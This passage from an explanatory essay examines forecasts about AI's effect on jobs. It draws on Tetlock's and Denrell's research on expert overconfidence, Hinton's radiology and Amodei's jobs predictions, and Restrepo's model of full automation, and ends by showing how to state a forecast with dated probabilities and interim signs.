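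*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result for consecutive steps. The benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so large gains arrive only once AI is good enough to do several in a row. Both results make dates hard to predict, because an employer may change little for years and then a lot at once.

AI may eventually take over the last task too. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds that demand for human work in the remaining steps rises while automation is partial, but that demand for human work falls once every step is automated.

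Radiologists' pay has risen as AI has taken on parts of their work, which fits the model, though the shortage of radiologists could explain the rise on its own. Programmers still have valuable work in design and review. But beginners are less likely to benefit, because the person who did the automated tasks may not be the one who does the remaining tasks. If AI writes the first draft and a senior lawyer checks it, the checking becomes more valuable but the junior lawyer gains nothing. The Stanford payroll data are consistent with this, since employment in occupations exposed to AI has weakened for young workers but not for experienced ones.

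### Bold forecasts get the attention

Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from hundreds of experts, covering 82,361 questions according to the Journal of Accountancy. When the experts gave an event a 90 percent chance, it happened only about 70 percent of the time. The specialists the media sought out did worse than their less famous colleagues.

In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes two groups who were especially overconfident between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave their optimistic scenarios a 65 percent chance, but only 15 percent of those scenarios happened. "Doomsters" gave their pessimistic scenarios a 70 percent chance, and 12 percent happened. If everyone in each group had stated exactly those probabilities, their average Brier scores would be about 0.38 and 0.44, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent.

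Tetlock found that how people thought was the best predictor of their accuracy. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, forecast less accurately than "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and qualify their conclusions. He argues that broadcasters prefer hedgehogs because a confident story keeps an audience's attention, and that forecasters who claim too much rarely face consequences for being wrong.

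A bold forecast that comes true is weak evidence of skill. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists gave the Wall Street Journal. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others (Denrell 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). One economist correctly predicted high inflation after meeting a maker of $250 jeans who couldn't keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

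Someone who often makes extreme forecasts will sometimes be right about an extreme event. If a slump happens one year in ten, a forecaster who predicts one every year will predict every slump but be wrong nine years out of ten. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang derive their result from a formal model and report two laboratory experiments consistent with it.

Hinton was famous for having been right about neural networks when many AI researchers doubted them. Denrell's findings suggest that this success was a poor guide to whether his next bold forecast would come true. They don't show that Hinton is a poor forecaster, because, unlike an economist predicting inflation, he helped to make his prediction about neural networks come true.

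People also tend to test the forecasts they remember, and far more people remember Amodei's code forecast than the lower one Arvind Krishna made the same month. A collection of famous forecasts will therefore contain too many bold ones, and their failures make forecasters in general look less accurate than they are.

Amodei also has a commercial interest. Forecasting that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts makes Anthropic's products look powerful to customers and investors. But such forecasts can also hurt the company by frightening the public and encouraging governments to regulate it. Lichtenberg suggests two possible reasons for Amodei's more hopeful tone in May 2026. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the "bloodbath" warnings may have become too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

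A month later Amodei again warned of lasting job losses, which doesn't fit the idea that he was simply trying to protect the company's image. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's own head of economics published evidence in July that AI had not raised unemployment. The company's interests are a good reason to check Amodei's forecasts against outside data, but they don't show that he is wrong or insincere.

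### Knowing the technology but not the job

Gans's distinction between Hinton's prediction and his advice helps explain the miss. To give good advice about training, Hinton would have had to know what radiologists do all day, how many scans doctors would order and who would be legally responsible for the results. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, but came to doubt the advice after he and his co-authors researched radiologists' work for their book.

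Outsiders easily underestimate what a job involves. Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison, suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be automated by automating a list of well-defined tasks. Automating other people's jobs this way seems plausible because we don't know the details of their work. Narayanan also said that he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. That goes too far, but his point about outsiders doesn't depend on it.

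People who know a job well can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how hard it is to automate. They may also have an interest in saying so. Expertise in a subject also doesn't seem to help much with forecasting. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, though they clearly outperformed undergraduates.

This explanation works well for Hinton and may apply to Amodei's jobs forecast, which covers law, finance and consulting. It doesn't explain his code forecast. Amodei runs a company full of programmers and could see how much of their code AI was writing, but he still got the date wrong.

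The same caution applies to using radiology as a guide to other work. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the profession is unusual and that offhand remarks by AI researchers aren't reliable economic forecasts. If so, Hinton's failed forecast is weak evidence about what will happen to junior analysts, who, unlike radiologists, have no licence to protect them.

### What if AI could do every task?

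Most of these arguments depend on people still having something to do that AI can't. If AI could do every task, higher demand would create work for machines, and no human task would be left to become more valuable. The past would then be a poor guide, because no earlier technology could do everything.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them and keep some supplementary work for themselves.

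Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power is still scarce. But no employer pays a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If a computer can do a bookkeeper's work for $30,000 a year (an invented figure), the bookkeeper's pay can't stay above that, however rich the economy becomes, so labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

How quickly wages change also depends on what delays automation. They adjust gradually if the constraint is a shortage of computing power, but can move suddenly if it is AI's abilities. In that second case, wages always drop when AI becomes able to do the last task that people with a particular skill could do. Until then, those workers may have been earning more than ever, so high pay and plentiful jobs don't prove that an occupation, including radiology, is safe.

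In a published reply in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that AI may be able to do a task long before it is cheap enough to be worth using. They cite a study estimating that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also point out that some work is valuable because a person does it, as in sport.

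AI has improved a great deal since then, which weakens arguments based on what it can't do, but not the argument about cost. Cost is less of a barrier to automating office work than work that needs cameras and other equipment, because an employer can often give office work to a model that already exists.

Another reply is that Restrepo describes where the economy might end up but gives no date. If full automation does come, Amodei's forecast could be right about the direction but wrong about 2030. In July 2026, Anthropic's data showed no occupation in which Claude did all the tasks. However, a single occupation could disappear well before AI can do everything, and entry-level jobs may have fewer tasks that are hard to automate. The arguments for continued demand for workers are therefore stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades, and weaker for beginners than for experienced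 staff.

Restrepo and his critics also disagree about whether workers would benefit. He calculates that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's economy is already partly automated, so future wages should be compared with current wages, and could be lower. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep more of the income.

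### How to state a better forecast

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by naming a measure, giving probabilities for several dates and saying what should happen along the way. Amodei's jobs forecast could take this form (the probabilities are invented):

- **Measure:** in the ADP payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations falls to half or less of what it would have been if it had kept pace with other young workers' employment since November 2022.
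- **Probabilities:** 5 percent by May 2028, 20 percent by May 2030 and 50 percent by May 2040.
- **Interim sign:** the shortfall, which was 19 percent in June 2026, reaches 30 percent by May 2028.

Giving probabilities for several dates helps readers tell whether a forecaster was wrong about the direction or about the speed. Someone who gives 20 percent for 2030 and 50 percent for 2040 believes that large losses are quite likely but will probably take longer than five years. The word "could" doesn't convey that. The measure doesn't show whether AI caused the losses, so a forecaster who wants to claim that it will needs to make a separate forecast.

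The interim sign lets people learn from the forecast before 2030. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance of seeing the sign if employment is going to halve by 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the probability for 2030 should rise from 20 percent to:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 percent

If it doesn't appear, the probability should fall to about 5 percent. Writing these numbers down in advance helps because people change their minds too little. Collins reports that when events surprised Tetlock's experts, foxes moved their probabilities by about 59 percent of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. In this example, a typical fox would go from 20 percent to about 48 percent, and a typical hedgehog only to about 29 percent.

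Governments and employers can also average several forecasts instead of relying on one. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out.
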